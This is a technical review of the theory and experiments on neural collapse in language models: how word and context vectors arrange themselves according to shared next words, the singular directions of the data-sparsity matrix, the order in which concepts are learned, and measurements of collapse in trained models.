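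In the symmetric case, there are again four words, with six contexts, one for each pair of words. All the labels are soft and every word shares a context with every other, yet the word vectors still form a simplex. The context vectors reflect the overlaps, with a cosine of 0 between contexts that share one word and -1 between contexts that share none. Soft labels alone are therefore not enough to bring "dog" closer to "trout" than to "rose", because "dog" also has to share more contexts with "trout".

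### Dog, trout, rose and oak

When four contexts each allow a single, different word, the data-sparsity matrix is $I - \frac14\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$. Its three nonzero singular values all equal 1, and the cosine between any two word vectors is -1/3, so the vectors form a simplex.

Now add "My favourite animal is the", which allows "dog" and "trout", and "My favourite plant is the", which allows "rose" and "oak". The matrix has two more columns:

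$$\tilde S = \frac14\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 & -1 & -1 & 2 & -2 \\ -1 & 3 & -1 & -1 & 2 & -2 \\ -1 & -1 & 3 & -1 & -2 & 2 \\ -1 & -1 & -1 & 3 & -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its singular values are √3, 1 and 1. The strongest layer has the row pattern (1, 1, -1, -1), which separates the animals from the plants. The other two separate "dog" from "trout" and "rose" from "oak".

With n contexts of each shared kind instead of one, the largest singular value is $\sigma = \sqrt{1+2n}$ and the others remain at 1. The Gram matrix of the word vectors is the square root of $\tilde S \tilde S^\top$, which works out as

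$$I - \tfrac14 \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top + \frac{\sigma-1}{4}\, s s^\top, \qquad s = (1, 1, -1, -1)^\top.$$

Every word vector has squared length (σ + 2)/4. Two words of the same kind have inner product (σ - 2)/4, and two words of different kinds have -σ/4. Dividing gives the cosines:

$$\cos(\text{dog}, \text{trout}) = \frac{\sigma-2}{\sigma+2}, \qquad \cos(\text{dog}, \text{rose}) = -\frac{\sigma}{\sigma+2}.$$

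| Shared contexts of each kind | Singular values | Dog and trout | Dog and rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | -0.33 | -0.33 |
| 1 | √3, 1, 1 | -0.07 | -0.46 |
| 4 | 3, 1, 1 | 0.20 | -0.60 |
| 100 | 14.2, 1, 1 | 0.75 | -0.88 |

These values are exact for the unconstrained features model, because $\tilde S$ passes the test in every row of the table. The four shared contexts in the third row must be four different texts, because repeating one text four times adds no column to the matrix and so doesn't change the values.

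In this scaling, the squared distance between "dog" and "trout" is 2 in every row. The squared distance between "dog" and "rose" is σ + 1, which grows from 2 in the first row to 4 in the third. The shared contexts move the plants away from the animals without changing the distance within each pair.

The geometry depends on the singular values in the Gram matrix $U\Sigma U^\top$. If all V - 1 possible singular values are equal, this matrix is proportional to the Gram matrix of a simplex. If they are unequal, the words spread further along some directions than others. In this example, the unequal values produce a hierarchy, with a wide split between animals and plants and a narrower one within each pair.

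Whether the hierarchy follows meaning depends on what makes the singular values unequal. In the SELI geometry, the cause is differences in class size. Zhao's 2025 thesis, *The implicit geometry of language*, reports that reweighting the loss on imbalanced data flattens the singular values. By the rule above, this should bring the vectors closer to a simplex.

The context vectors do something less expected. Take the third row of the table, and compare the context that allows only "dog" with the one that allows only "trout". Their cosine has *fallen*, from -0.33 to -0.71. The cosine between the "dog" context and the "rose" context has risen to -0.14. In coordinates along the three singular directions, the vectors are:

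| | Animal or plant | Dog or trout | Rose or oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vector of "dog" | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Word vector of "trout" | 0.87 | -0.71 | 0 |
| Word vector of "rose" | -0.87 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Context that allows only "dog" | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Context that allows only "trout" | 0.29 | -0.71 | 0 |
| Context that allows only "rose" | -0.29 | 0 | 0.71 |

The vector for the "dog" context must score "dog" above "trout" by the same margin as above "rose". The word vectors for animals and plants already differ widely, so a small first coordinate in the context vector is enough to rule out "rose". Most of the context vector's length lies along the direction that separates "dog" from "trout". So in this theory, word vectors can cluster by kind even though the vectors of one-word contexts are farther apart within a kind than between kinds.

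For large datasets, Zhao and colleagues use a proxy that takes even less compute. It leaves out the square root and compares the word vectors with $\tilde S \tilde S^\top$ and the context vectors with $\tilde S^\top \tilde S$. This preserves the pattern among the words but exaggerates it, with cosines of 0.64 and -0.82 in the third row instead of 0.20 and -0.60. For the one-word contexts, it gives -0.33 for every pair, so it does not show the reversal.

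### Experiments on small texts

Zhao and colleagues first trained the unconstrained features model itself, with 10 words, 10 dimensions and 95 contexts with random soft labels. The logits grew in the predicted direction and their finite part stayed close to F. They then trained transformers on three small sets of text:

| | Hand-written sentences | Simplified TinyStories | 100 stories from TinyStories |
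|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 30 | 104 | 128 |
| Tokens per context | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Distinct contexts | 16 | about 400 | about 100,000 |
| Layers | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Vector width | 128 | 128 | 256 |
| Final gap between loss and entropy | about 0.0001 | about 0.0001 | about 0.001 |

In the hand-written set, every context has three possible next words. For example, "Lily wants to try the" continues with "soup" half the time and with "game" or "movie" a quarter of the time each.

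For the two smaller sets, the patterns of cosines agreed closely across four sources: the transformer, the unconstrained features model trained on the same labels, the exact G from a numerical solver, and the data-sparsity matrix. Their similarity, measured with an index designed for comparing images, rose towards 1 (identical) during training. In Simplified TinyStories, the context vectors of "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" were nearly parallel. The word vectors grouped by part of speech, with verbs such as "go", "eat" and "sing" in one group and adjectives such as "clever", "fat" and "furry" in another.

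Shared wording is a possible confound in this dataset. To get several contexts with the same support set, Zhao and colleagues took frequent contexts and replaced some of their words with synonyms, so contexts with equal support also shared much of their wording. A transformer might give them similar vectors for that reason alone. But the unconstrained features model produced the same pattern without receiving the wording, so the labels are enough to explain it.

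The 100 stories involved no such editing. Zhao and colleagues compared 100 contexts from them, ten for each of ten support sets. They chose support sets with more than two members because larger sets make the pattern easier to see. Contexts with equal support had closely aligned vectors, and contexts with no next token in common had low cosines. The word vectors showed no visible structure, perhaps because the vocabulary had only 128 tokens, probably mostly letters and word fragments. The evidence for word vectors therefore comes from vocabularies of 30 and 104 words. The paper also has no null baseline, such as the index for shuffled support sets, so one cannot tell how much of the agreement would arise by chance.

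### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorem requires at least as many dimensions as tokens (or one fewer, since the word vectors sum to zero), but current language models have dozens of tokens per dimension. Zhao and colleagues argue that the requirement doesn't limit the number of contexts, which can far exceed the number of dimensions, and that the geometry is still informative with this many dimensions. In a November 2024 talk on their work, Thrampoulidis called the requirement "limiting but nontrivial".

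They also expect the condition can be relaxed. If the support sets of natural language allow a G with few layers, the vectors need only as many dimensions as G has layers. As a first check, they trained a ten-layer transformer on the 104-word dataset with final vectors of 64 dimensions instead of 128. The loss fell more slowly, but the context vectors were arranged similarly. This test had only 1.6 tokens per dimension, so it is weak evidence about a model with 50 tokens per dimension.

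Treating the context vectors as free parameters is a second idealisation. Zhao and colleagues argue that the results hold for any architecture expressive enough to bring the loss down to the entropy, but their experiments suggest that this is hard to do. A multilayer perceptron, a simpler kind of network, got only to within about 0.01 of the entropy, despite having about eight times as many parameters as the transformer. It reproduced the coarse pattern of cosines but not the fine one.

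The clearest deviation appeared when Zhao and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 200 stories, one character at a time, with contexts of 1 to 16 characters. Contexts that ended in the same characters had similar vectors even when their support sets differed, so the network evidently kept some of the similarity between its inputs. They leave open whether a larger network or better optimisation would remove the effect. This matters most for long contexts, most of which have one-hot labels.

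The theory also describes the end of a very long training run. The transformer trained on Simplified TinyStories made 30,000 passes over its data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that current models do not reach this stage, but say that the final patterns appeared early in their own runs and that some abilities of neural networks emerge only after prolonged training.

The theorem describes the best solution as weight decay approaches zero. The link between that solution and gradient descent is established only for certain convex problems, and in 2024 Zhao and colleagues called it a heuristic for their own problem. Zhao later reported a proof that gradient descent itself makes contexts with equal support collapse. Neither result covers AdamW, the optimiser used to train the transformers.

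In the limit, a pair seen once counts as much as a pair seen a million times. A single misprint, "In the river we saw a rose", would add "rose" to the support set and change the final direction of the context vector. But if "rose" follows a context once for every million times that "dog" does, the finite part F contains a difference of log 1,000,000, or 13.8, between their logits. The growing part dominates only when ρ is much larger than that, and by then words outside the support set have probabilities far below one in a million. Until that point, a model treats the misprint almost like a word that never occurred. Frequencies should therefore still affect the geometry at any realistic stage of training.

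Zhao and colleagues defend their focus on zeros by comparing it with earlier theory. An influential analysis of word2vec, a 2013 method for computing word vectors, derived the vectors from the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. This logarithm is minus infinity for pairs that never occur together, so practitioners replaced it with a finite value. The new theory keeps the frequencies in F, which resembles the word2vec table, and puts the zeros in a separate part. The experiments provide little evidence about extreme frequencies, because Simplified TinyStories has fewer than eight examples per context on average. The November 2024 talk lists how strongly unequal word frequencies affect convergence as an open question.

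## Concepts as singular directions, and the order in which they are learned

In the example with four words, the strongest layer of the data-sparsity matrix separated the animals from the plants, although the training text did not label either kind. Zhao and Thrampoulidis propose that, in general, every singular direction of the matrix is a latent concept, one that the text never names, and that a network learns these concepts in the order of their singular values.

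### Reading a singular direction

A singular direction has a strength $\sigma_k$, a column $u_k$ with one entry per word, and a column $v_k$ with one entry per context. Words whose entries have the same sign are on the same side of the concept. An entry with a larger absolute value means a stronger association, and a word with an entry near zero is neutral. The entries for contexts work the same way. Every direction has words on both sides, because the entries of $u_k$ add up to zero. The choice of positive side is arbitrary, since flipping all the signs in both $u_k$ and $v_k$ leaves the matrix unchanged.

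With four shared contexts of each kind, the directions in the example are:

| | Singular value | dog | trout | rose | oak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or plant | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | -0.5 | -0.5 |
| Dog or trout | 1 | 0.71 | -0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Rose or oak | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | -0.71 |

The SVD gives only the numbers, so a human reader has to supply the names on the left. On the context side of the animal-plant direction, the entry for "My favourite animal is the" is 0.33, and the entry for the context that allows only "dog" is half that.

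The two directions with a singular value of 1 are not unique. The columns (0.5, -0.5, 0.5, -0.5) and (0.5, -0.5, -0.5, 0.5) fit the matrix just as well, but the first groups "dog" with "rose" and "trout" with "oak", which doesn't correspond to any obvious concept. When two singular values are equal, the data determine only the plane that their directions span. A survey, *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), notes a similar ambiguity in trained networks, where directions with close singular values span the same space in neighbouring layers but the individual directions don't necessarily match. A real corpus probably has many close singular values, so a small change in the text could rotate the weaker directions considerably.

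To carry a direction into the model's vector space, Zhao and Thrampoulidis add up the word vectors, weighted by their entries:

$$W^\top u_k = \sum_z u_k[z]\, w_z.$$

For the animal-plant direction, this sum is $\frac{1}{2}(\text{dog} + \text{trout} - \text{rose} - \text{oak})$, which is (1.73, 0, 0) in the coordinates of the previous section. The weighted sum of the context vectors, $Hv_k$, gives the same vector, because both sums equal $\sqrt{\sigma_k}$ times the k-th axis of the space that words and contexts share. (The paper prints $\sigma_k$ instead of $\sqrt{\sigma_k}$, which affects the length but not the direction.) A concept therefore has a single direction, and the inner product with it measures how strongly any word or context belongs to either side of the concept.

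### Grouping words by sign

Zhao and Thrampoulidis do not expect each direction to match something a person would name. They look for meaning in combinations of signs instead, with a procedure they call orthant-based clustering (an orthant is the equivalent of a quadrant in more than two dimensions):

1. Choose p directions, usually the p strongest.
2. Put two words in the same group if their entries have the same sign in all p directions.
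3. Rank the words in a group by typicality, the sum of the sizes of their p entries, $\sum_i |u_{k_i}[z]|$.

Five directions allow 32 sign patterns, and seven allow 128. The idea of typicality comes from *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), which uses the size of an item's entry to define what psychologists mean when they call a sparrow a more typical bird than a penguin.

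The paper's main illustration uses a reduced vocabulary from TinyStories. The strongest direction alone gives groups too broad to interpret, but the words with positive entries in both of the two strongest directions are verbs. The third direction splits these verbs into past tense (positive entries) and present tense (negative entries). The fifth then separates the present-tense group into action verbs and forms ending in "-ing".

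An added direction can only split existing groups, so the method produces a tree from any data, even random numbers. The finding is that some branches match grammar. In the paper's toy data on organisms, the branches run from animals to mammals to felines, but Zhao and Thrampoulidis got them by combining the first, second and fourth directions and skipping the third.

The method handles neutral words poorly. In the example, "rose" has an entry of exactly 0 in the dog-trout direction, so it has no sign there and belongs to no group. In real data the entry would be slightly above or below zero, and noise would determine its group. The typicality ranking does not reliably place such words low, because a large entry in one direction compensates for a tiny one in another.

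### TinyStories, WikiText and GPT-2

Zhao and Thrampoulidis applied the method to two reduced datasets, one from TinyStories and one from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each has 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts, which they sampled from the frequent contexts of two to six tokens. They computed the data-sparsity matrix and its SVD without training a network, so the groups they found describe the text itself.

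Building the data-sparsity matrix for GPT-2 would have taken too much computation, so they took the SVD of the model's word vectors instead. They also cut 50,000 passages of 11 tokens into 500,000 contexts of one to ten tokens, and computed each context's entries from GPT-2's context vectors. This experiment can reveal groups among GPT-2's word vectors, but not whether the same groups appear in the data-sparsity matrix of its training text.

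In the reduced datasets, most single directions had no recognisable theme, but combinations of the five to seven strongest did. The themes in TinyStories were past-tense verbs, present-tense verbs, prepositions and proper names; those in WikiText were months, numbers, units, and a group of prepositions and conjunctions. Most of these categories are grammatical, which Zhao and Thrampoulidis attribute to the small samples and simple contexts. They also present groups from GPT-2, found by combining four, five and six directions, as evidence that richer text leads to richer meanings.

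Groups of contexts matched the groups of words that had the same signs. Contexts such as "want to" and "have to" matched infinitives, and contexts ending in "was so" or "was very" matched descriptive adjectives. Some matching is expected, because the SVD pairs contexts with the words that follow them.

The evidence for interpretability consists of word clouds. For each group, Zhao and Thrampoulidis displayed the 40 most typical words or contexts and judged the theme by eye. They did not score the groups against a dictionary or ask independent raters. They chose the number of directions for the reduced datasets the same way, keeping the values that gave the most interpretable results. They also did not include a null baseline, such as groups obtained after shuffling which words follow which contexts.

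Some of the groups are nevertheless too specific to be accidents. If words were sorted into 32 groups at random, five given months would land in the same group about once in a million tries. With 1,000 words and 32 groups, a group has 31 words on average, so a cloud of 40 words usually shows the whole group, with little room to pick the best examples. The GPT-2 clouds are more selective, because 64 groups would average 785 tokens each, and a cloud of 40 shows about 5 percent of that.

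The word clouds cannot show how many of the groups are coherent, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis acknowledge that only some sign patterns contain related words. It is also unclear whether the signs matter, because k-means, a standard clustering method, also found past-tense verbs, proper names and numbers when applied to the same five or six directions. The strongest directions together evidently contain grammatical information, but the case for signs as the right way to extract it is weak.

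### Why strong directions come first

To explain why children generally learn broad categories before narrow ones, Saxe and colleagues studied a network made only of two layers of weights. The network takes an item, such as "canary", and predicts its properties, such as "can fly". Zhao and Thrampoulidis noticed that the unconstrained features model has the same form, with contexts in place of items, words in place of properties, and H and W as the two layers.

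The exact solution requires a different loss. Instead of cross-entropy, training minimises the squared distance between the logits and the data-sparsity matrix:

$$\min_{W,H}\; \tfrac12 \|\tilde S - WH\|^2.$$

The learning order then follows in a few steps.

1. Gradient descent with very small steps changes W at the rate $(\tilde S - WH)H^\top$ and H at the rate $W^\top(\tilde S - WH)$.
2. Suppose W and H start out tiny and aligned with the singular directions. They then stay aligned, and each direction develops independently of the others. Let $a_k$ be the strength of direction k in the logits, to which W and H each contribute a factor $\sqrt{a_k}$.
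3. Each factor grows at the rate $(\sigma_k - a_k)\sqrt{a_k}$, so their product obeys
$$\frac{da_k}{dt} = 2a_k(\sigma_k - a_k).$$
4. The solution is an S-shaped curve. From a starting strength ε, it reaches half its final height at the time
$$T_k = \frac{1}{2\sigma_k}\ln\!\Big(\frac{\sigma_k}{\varepsilon} - 1\Big).$$

When ε is very small, the logarithm is nearly the same for all directions, so the learning time is nearly proportional to $1/\sigma_k$. With singular values of 3 and 1, the finer splits take 2.6 times as long to learn as the animal-plant split for ε = 0.001, and 2.8 times as long for ε = 0.000001. The ratio approaches 3 as ε goes to zero. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) states the general result that if one singular value is larger than the next, then with a small enough initialization there is a period when the network has fully learned the stronger direction and almost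 nothing of the weaker one.

The four words go through the following stages when ε is 0.001. The percentages are shares of each direction's final strength.

| Time | Animal or plant | Dog or trout | Cosine of "dog" and "trout" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | -0.33 |
| 1 | 12% | 1% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 98% | 5% | 0.93 |
| 3 | 100% | 29% | 0.68 |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 0.22 |

So "dog" and "trout" become almost parallel before they separate again. Meanwhile, in the context that allows only "dog", the network mistakenly gives "trout" a logit of 0.22 at time 2, nearly as high as the 0.27 of "dog". The logit of "trout" should end at -0.25. Saxe and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that learned about canaries, salmon, oaks and roses. For a while, it predicted more and more strongly that salmon can fly. They compare this to young children who believe that worms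 have bones, a belief they could not have learned from experience.

The order depends on training W and H together. Each grows at a rate proportional to the other's size, so a small difference in strength between directions leads to a large difference in when they are learned. Saxe and colleagues showed that with a single layer of weights, all directions approach their final strength at the same rate, whatever their singular values. The proof assumes an aligned start for convenience, but in simulations by both groups, networks with small random starting weights followed nearly the same curves.

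A model with d dimensions can represent at most d singular directions, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis conjecture that next-token training keeps those with the largest singular values. With squared loss, the best solution keeps these directions, and their test with three dimensions ended with the three largest. They have not tested the conjecture under cross-entropy.

### When the strongest direction is not the broadest

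In the theory, directions with larger singular values are learned first, and whether this order runs from coarse to fine depends on the data. Saxe and colleagues generated artificial organisms by letting features mutate at random along the branches of an evolutionary tree. In such data, broad distinctions have larger singular values than narrow ones, because the features linked to them vary together across more items. But they also constructed hierarchies in which an intermediate level, such as birds against fish, has the largest singular values and is learned first because the categories at that level are very different from each other. Other features, such as male and female, cut across the hierarchy and get their own directions.

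Differences in class frequency alone can make a network learn a finer distinction before a broader one. In the earlier example of four classes, two of them ten times as frequent as the others, the singular values are 3.16 for the distinction between the two frequent classes, 2.35 for frequent against rare, and 1 for the distinction between the two rare classes. The network should therefore learn to tell the two frequent classes apart before it learns to separate frequent from rare.

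Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, observed this order in a small image classifier trained with cross-entropy on handwritten digits. The classifier distinguished the frequent digits from one another by step 40, frequent from rare digits by step 150, and the rare digits from one another at step 183. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss removed most of the delay, and all the distinctions improved together by step 70. In the squared-loss model, weighting classes in inverse proportion to the square root of their frequency makes the network learn the distinctions among rare classes at the same time as those among frequent classes.

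In text, a common word follows many more distinct contexts than a rare one, so its row in the data-sparsity matrix has many more ones. Some of the strongest directions may therefore reflect word frequency. This could be one reason single directions rarely have a recognisable theme.

### Cross-entropy and the choice of optimiser

Experiments support this learning order for cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models, but it has not been proved. Zhao and Thrampoulidis tracked the singular values of the logits in the unconstrained features model. The values that ended up largest began to grow first, and the order stayed the same as all of them grew without limit. The two researchers also trained a two-layer transformer on the organism sentences. By epoch 20 it had learned the broad classes of animals and plants, and it learned finer ones such as "lives in water" between epochs 40 and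 200. In other text data, Zhao found that part of speech emerged before finer categories.

Softmax makes a proof difficult because it couples the directions. When one grows, it changes the probabilities, and so the rate at which the others grow. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, found a special starting point from which the singular directions stay fixed under cross-entropy, and proved that training then converges to the simplex. The singular values still influence each other, and they follow independent S-shaped curves only for a short time early in training, while the logits are small. The proof also assumes balanced one-hot labels, for which all the singular values of the data are equal, so there is no order of learning to establish. According to *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, it is unclear even for squared loss whether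 networks learn coupled directions in sequence.

The beginning of training under cross-entropy also depends on a different table. While the logits are near zero, softmax gives every word a probability of 1/V, and the gradient for word z in context j is proportional to

$$\pi_j\,(p_{jz} - 1/V).$$

The early growth rates are thus the singular values of a table of centred probabilities, weighted by how often each context occurs. If all contexts in the four-word example are equally common and the shared ones split evenly between their two words, the animal-plant direction is √3, or about 1.7, times as strong as the others. It is still the strongest, but by less than the factor of three that the squared-loss model predicts from the data-sparsity matrix.

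In *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression*, Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved a learning order under cross-entropy for a simpler setting, a classifier with fixed, nearly perpendicular inputs for each class. The classifier learns the classes from most to least frequent, and takes roughly (log K)/π time to learn a class with frequency π, where K is the number of classes. Similarity of meaning plays no part in this result because every class is equally unlike every other.

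The order in which concepts are learned also depends on the optimiser. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) compared gradient descent with Muon, an optimiser that gives all the singular directions of an update roughly equal size. On data about 12 organisms and 13 attributes, gradient descent learned the broad categories of animals and plants first, with a clear lead by step 20. Muon learned broad and narrow categories at similar rates, and both methods classified everything correctly by step 120. In a separate experiment with a linear model, Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, also learned at more even rates than gradient descent. A strict coarse-to-fine order is therefore a property of gradient descent on certain data, and models trained with Adam or Muon may follow it only loosely.

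## How far trained language models collapse, and what prevents the rest

The simplex and the geometry of shared next words are both optimal arrangements for idealised training problems. Wu and Papyan trained 230 small language models and measured each property of neural collapse to find out how close real models come to it. Abrahao later measured 14 public models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and found faults in several common measures, including some from an earlier version of the same work.

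### Measures of collapse

Wu and Papyan trained models with 3.4 to 205 million parameters, context vectors of 64 to 1,024 dimensions and 1 to 12 layers. They used weak or strong weight decay and made 1, 3 or 10 passes over TinyStories, each containing about 470 million predictions. For each token $c$, they computed the mean $\mu_c$ of its context vectors (the class mean) and the average squared distance $\sigma_c^2$ of those vectors from the mean. They centred the class means on their unweighted average $\bar\mu$, so rare tokens count as much as frequent ones.

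To measure how far the context vectors of each token had shrunk onto their mean, Wu and Papyan compared the spread within two tokens with the distance between their means:

$$\frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_{c'}^2}{2\,\|\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\|^2}\cdot\frac{1}{\|\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\|^k}.$$

The standard version has k = 0. They chose k = 2, which gives more weight to pairs of tokens with nearby means. They then averaged over all pairs, which would give zero under full collapse.

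The class means should also form a simplex, but at most 1,025 of the 29,233 tokens could fit into one here. Wu and Papyan still measured the variation in the lengths of the centred class means (on a logarithmic scale) and in the cosines between them. As a more attainable target, they used hyperspherical uniformity, an even spread of directions over a sphere. For this, they scaled every centred class mean to length 1 and took the logarithm of the inverse distance between each pair. In all three cases they divided the standard deviation by the mean, which would give zero for a simplex.

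The cosine between a token's word vector $w_c$ and its centered class mean $\mu_c - \bar\mu$ measures how well the two agree, and full collapse would bring it to 1. The relative spread of this cosine across tokens shows whether all tokens are misaligned to the same degree. The last measure is the proportion of predictions on held-out stories for which the token with the largest logit also has the nearest class mean.

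### What changed with size

Variation within a token fell steeply as the models grew, more with width than with depth. Longer training and stronger weight decay reduced it further. Zhao and colleagues also saw it fall during training in their 2026 experiments with small models on artificial languages. The lengths of the class means became more equal too.

However, the relative spread of the angles' cosines rose with model size, which Wu and Papyan take as a sign that overlap concentrates in certain pairs of tokens. They call the correlation between this spread and the loss negligible in one version of the paper and substantial in another. The measure is hard to interpret because its denominator, the mean cosine, is close to zero, which pushes its values into the thousands.

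Directions did spread more evenly over the sphere. The relative spread of the log distances fell from about 1 in the worst models to about 0.2 in the best. Wu and Papyan give no null baseline, but we can calculate one. Independent random directions would have a relative spread of about 0.18 in 64 dimensions and 0.05 in 1,024, where they are closer to perpendicular. So wider models would improve somewhat even if their directions were meaningless. The trained models are still several times less even than random directions, so some pairs of class means are much closer together than others. Wu and Papyan did not test whether the close pairs are related in meaning, as "dog" and "trout" are.

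The average cosine between word vectors and their class means rose from roughly 0.2 after one pass to between 0.3 and 0.4 after ten. Making the models wider or deeper did not consistently increase it. Random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have cosines within 0.03 of zero, so the alignment is real but far from complete. The measured cosines may be somewhat too low, because Wu and Papyan centred the class means but not the word vectors, and an offset shared by all word vectors can lower the cosines.

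The nearest class mean and the largest logit gave the same token for at most about 30 percent of held-out predictions. This agreement is far above chance for a choice among 29,233 tokens, and it generally increased with model size.

In one of their largest and longest-trained models, Wu and Papyan found that the class means of fifteen homonyms, including "bank" and "left", had an average length of 81, compared with 107 for all tokens. This fits the idea that a homonym's mean is shorter because it averages over unrelated contexts. But two of the fifteen had longer means than average. Frequency could also account for part of the difference, since Abrahao found in all 14 public models that frequent tokens have shorter class means.

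### Does collapse go with better prediction?

Across the collection, models closer to collapse usually had a lower loss on held-out stories. But larger and longer-trained models predict better for many reasons, so any measure that changes with size will correlate with the loss. To remove this confound, Wu and Papyan trained a two-layer, 768-dimensional model 21 times, changing only the order of the training data.

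The table gives R², the share of the variation in loss that a straight-line fit accounts for, for both experiments. The p value comes from shuffling the 21 losses among the models 10,000 times. It is the fraction of shuffles that gave a correlation at least as strong as the observed one.

| Measure | R², all models | R², 21 runs | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation within a token | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.049 |
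| Inequality of lengths | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Inequality of cosines | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.032 |
| Unevenness on the sphere | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Average alignment of word vectors and class means | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| Inequality of alignment | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Agreement of largest logit and nearest mean | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

Variation within a token is the measure most closely related to loss across all models, but it accounts for only a fifth of the differences in loss among models of the same size. Alignment hardly improves with size, but it does predict which of 21 equal-sized models is better.

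With seven measures, a p value just under 0.05 is weak evidence, because if the tests were independent, at least one would fall below 0.05 by chance about 30 percent of the time. Dividing 0.05 by seven gives a stricter threshold of 0.007. The p values for evenness, alignment and agreement are below this threshold, but the one for variation within a token is not.

Wu and Papyan conclude that collapse may contribute to good prediction. But the experiment cannot separate cause from effect, because a model that predicts better for some other reason might show more agreement as a result. All 21 models were also trained for a single pass over the data, with weak weight decay.

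### Why the average cosine is no evidence

A common argument for a simplex is that the average cosine between centred class means is close to $-1/(K-1)$. But any centred vectors of equal length have this average, as the corners of a square did earlier. Abrahao proves it in one line. Centred vectors $v_k$ of length r add up to zero, so

$$0 = \Big\|\sum_k v_k\Big\|^2 = Kr^2 + r^2\sum_{j\neq k}\cos(v_j, v_k),$$

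and the K(K - 1) cosines must add up to -K.

The average may not show how much pairs of the same kind differ from mixed pairs. For example, the words "dog", "trout", "rose" and "oak" form six pairs, of which two are of the same kind ("dog" with "trout" and "rose" with "oak") and four mix an animal with a plant.

| Shared contexts of each kind | Same kind | Different kinds | Mean cosine | Standard deviation |
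|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.33 | -0.33 | -0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | -0.07 | -0.46 | -0.33 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.20 | -0.60 | -0.33 | 0.38 |

The first row is a simplex and the last splits clearly into animals and plants, but their means are the same, so only the standard deviation distinguishes them.

Abrahao made this mistake in an earlier version of the work. Ten groups of tokens had a mean cosine of about -0.10, which Abrahao took as evidence of a simplex because it was close to the simplex value of -0.11. Random groups of the same tokens matched that value as well or better. Wu and Papyan's average cosine has the same weakness, but their conclusions rest mainly on measures of spread.

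### A measure that depends on length

A different problem with the extra power in Wu and Papyan's measure of variation is that it makes the measure depend on the scale of the context vectors. Doubling every context vector and halving every word vector leaves all logits, and therefore the model's predictions, unchanged. With k = 0 the measure is also unchanged, because variances and squared distances both grow by a factor of four, but with k = 2 it falls to a quarter of its value, as if the model had collapsed further.

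Wider models tend to have longer context vectors because they have more coordinates to add up. A measure with k = 2 will therefore tend to fall as models get wider, whether or not they collapse. Abrahao's earlier version reported a 145-fold improvement from the smallest to the largest model in the Pythia family, a set of public models that share their training data. Abrahao now attributes a factor of 64 to the difference in width, which assumes that lengths grow in proportion to width. If the coordinates kept their typical size, squared lengths would grow only eightfold. With k = 0, the trend disappeared, and the rank correlation between model size and variation was 0.64, where 1 would mean that every larger model varies more.

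The criticism applies to Wu and Papyan, who used the same formula with k = 2. In their plots, across all models, the average logarithm of the class means' length rises from about 2 to about 4, while the logarithm of the variation measure falls from about -2 to about -8. If distances between class means grow in proportion to their lengths, the increase in squared distance accounts for roughly 4 of the 6 units by which the logarithm of the variation measure falls. Among the models trained with a single pass over the data, it accounts for roughly 2 of 4 units.

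So longer vectors could account for half to two-thirds of the reported fall, and the rest would still be a real reduction. Agreement between the largest logit and the nearest mean also improved, and lengthening all context vectors equally doesn't affect that measure. Vector length is less of a problem in the comparison of 21 equal-sized models because they all have the same width.

### Where the variance lies

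To avoid the dependence on length, Abrahao divides the total variance of the context vectors into three parts and reports each as a share. The 14 models come from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, and the text is WikiText-103, a large collection of Wikipedia articles. K-means clustering first sorts the tokens into ten categories by their class means. Let $n_c$ be the number of contexts followed by token c, $m_k$ the mean context vector of category k, $N_k$ the number of contexts in it, and $\mu_G$ the mean of all context vectors. The total is then exactly

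$$\sum_c n_c\sigma_c^2 \;+\; \sum_c n_c\|\mu_c-m_{k(c)}\|^2 \;+\; \sum_k N_k\|m_k-\mu_G\|^2 .$$

The first term is the variation among contexts with the same next token. The second comes from differences between tokens of one category, and the third from differences between categories. The five models below cover the range:

| Model | Contexts of one token | Tokens of one category | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
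| Pythia-70M | 83% | 9% | 9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89% | 5% | 6% |
| GPT-2 Small | 91% | 5% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 69% | 4% | 28% |

Under neural collapse, the first column would be zero, but it is by far the largest in all 14 models. Differences between tokens of a category account for 4 to 13 percent, and differences between categories for 4 to 12 percent, except in GPT-2 XL, whose category means lie almost on one line. These results barely changed when Abrahao extended the measurement from about 500 frequent tokens to about 25,000.

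Model size has no consistent effect either. The share of the categories tends to fall with size in Pythia and Qwen2.5 and to rise in GPT-2. Abrahao infers that the data rather than the model's capacity determine the shares. The evidence for this is limited because every text compared is English. A sample from the Pile, a more varied collection, gave nearly the same shares.

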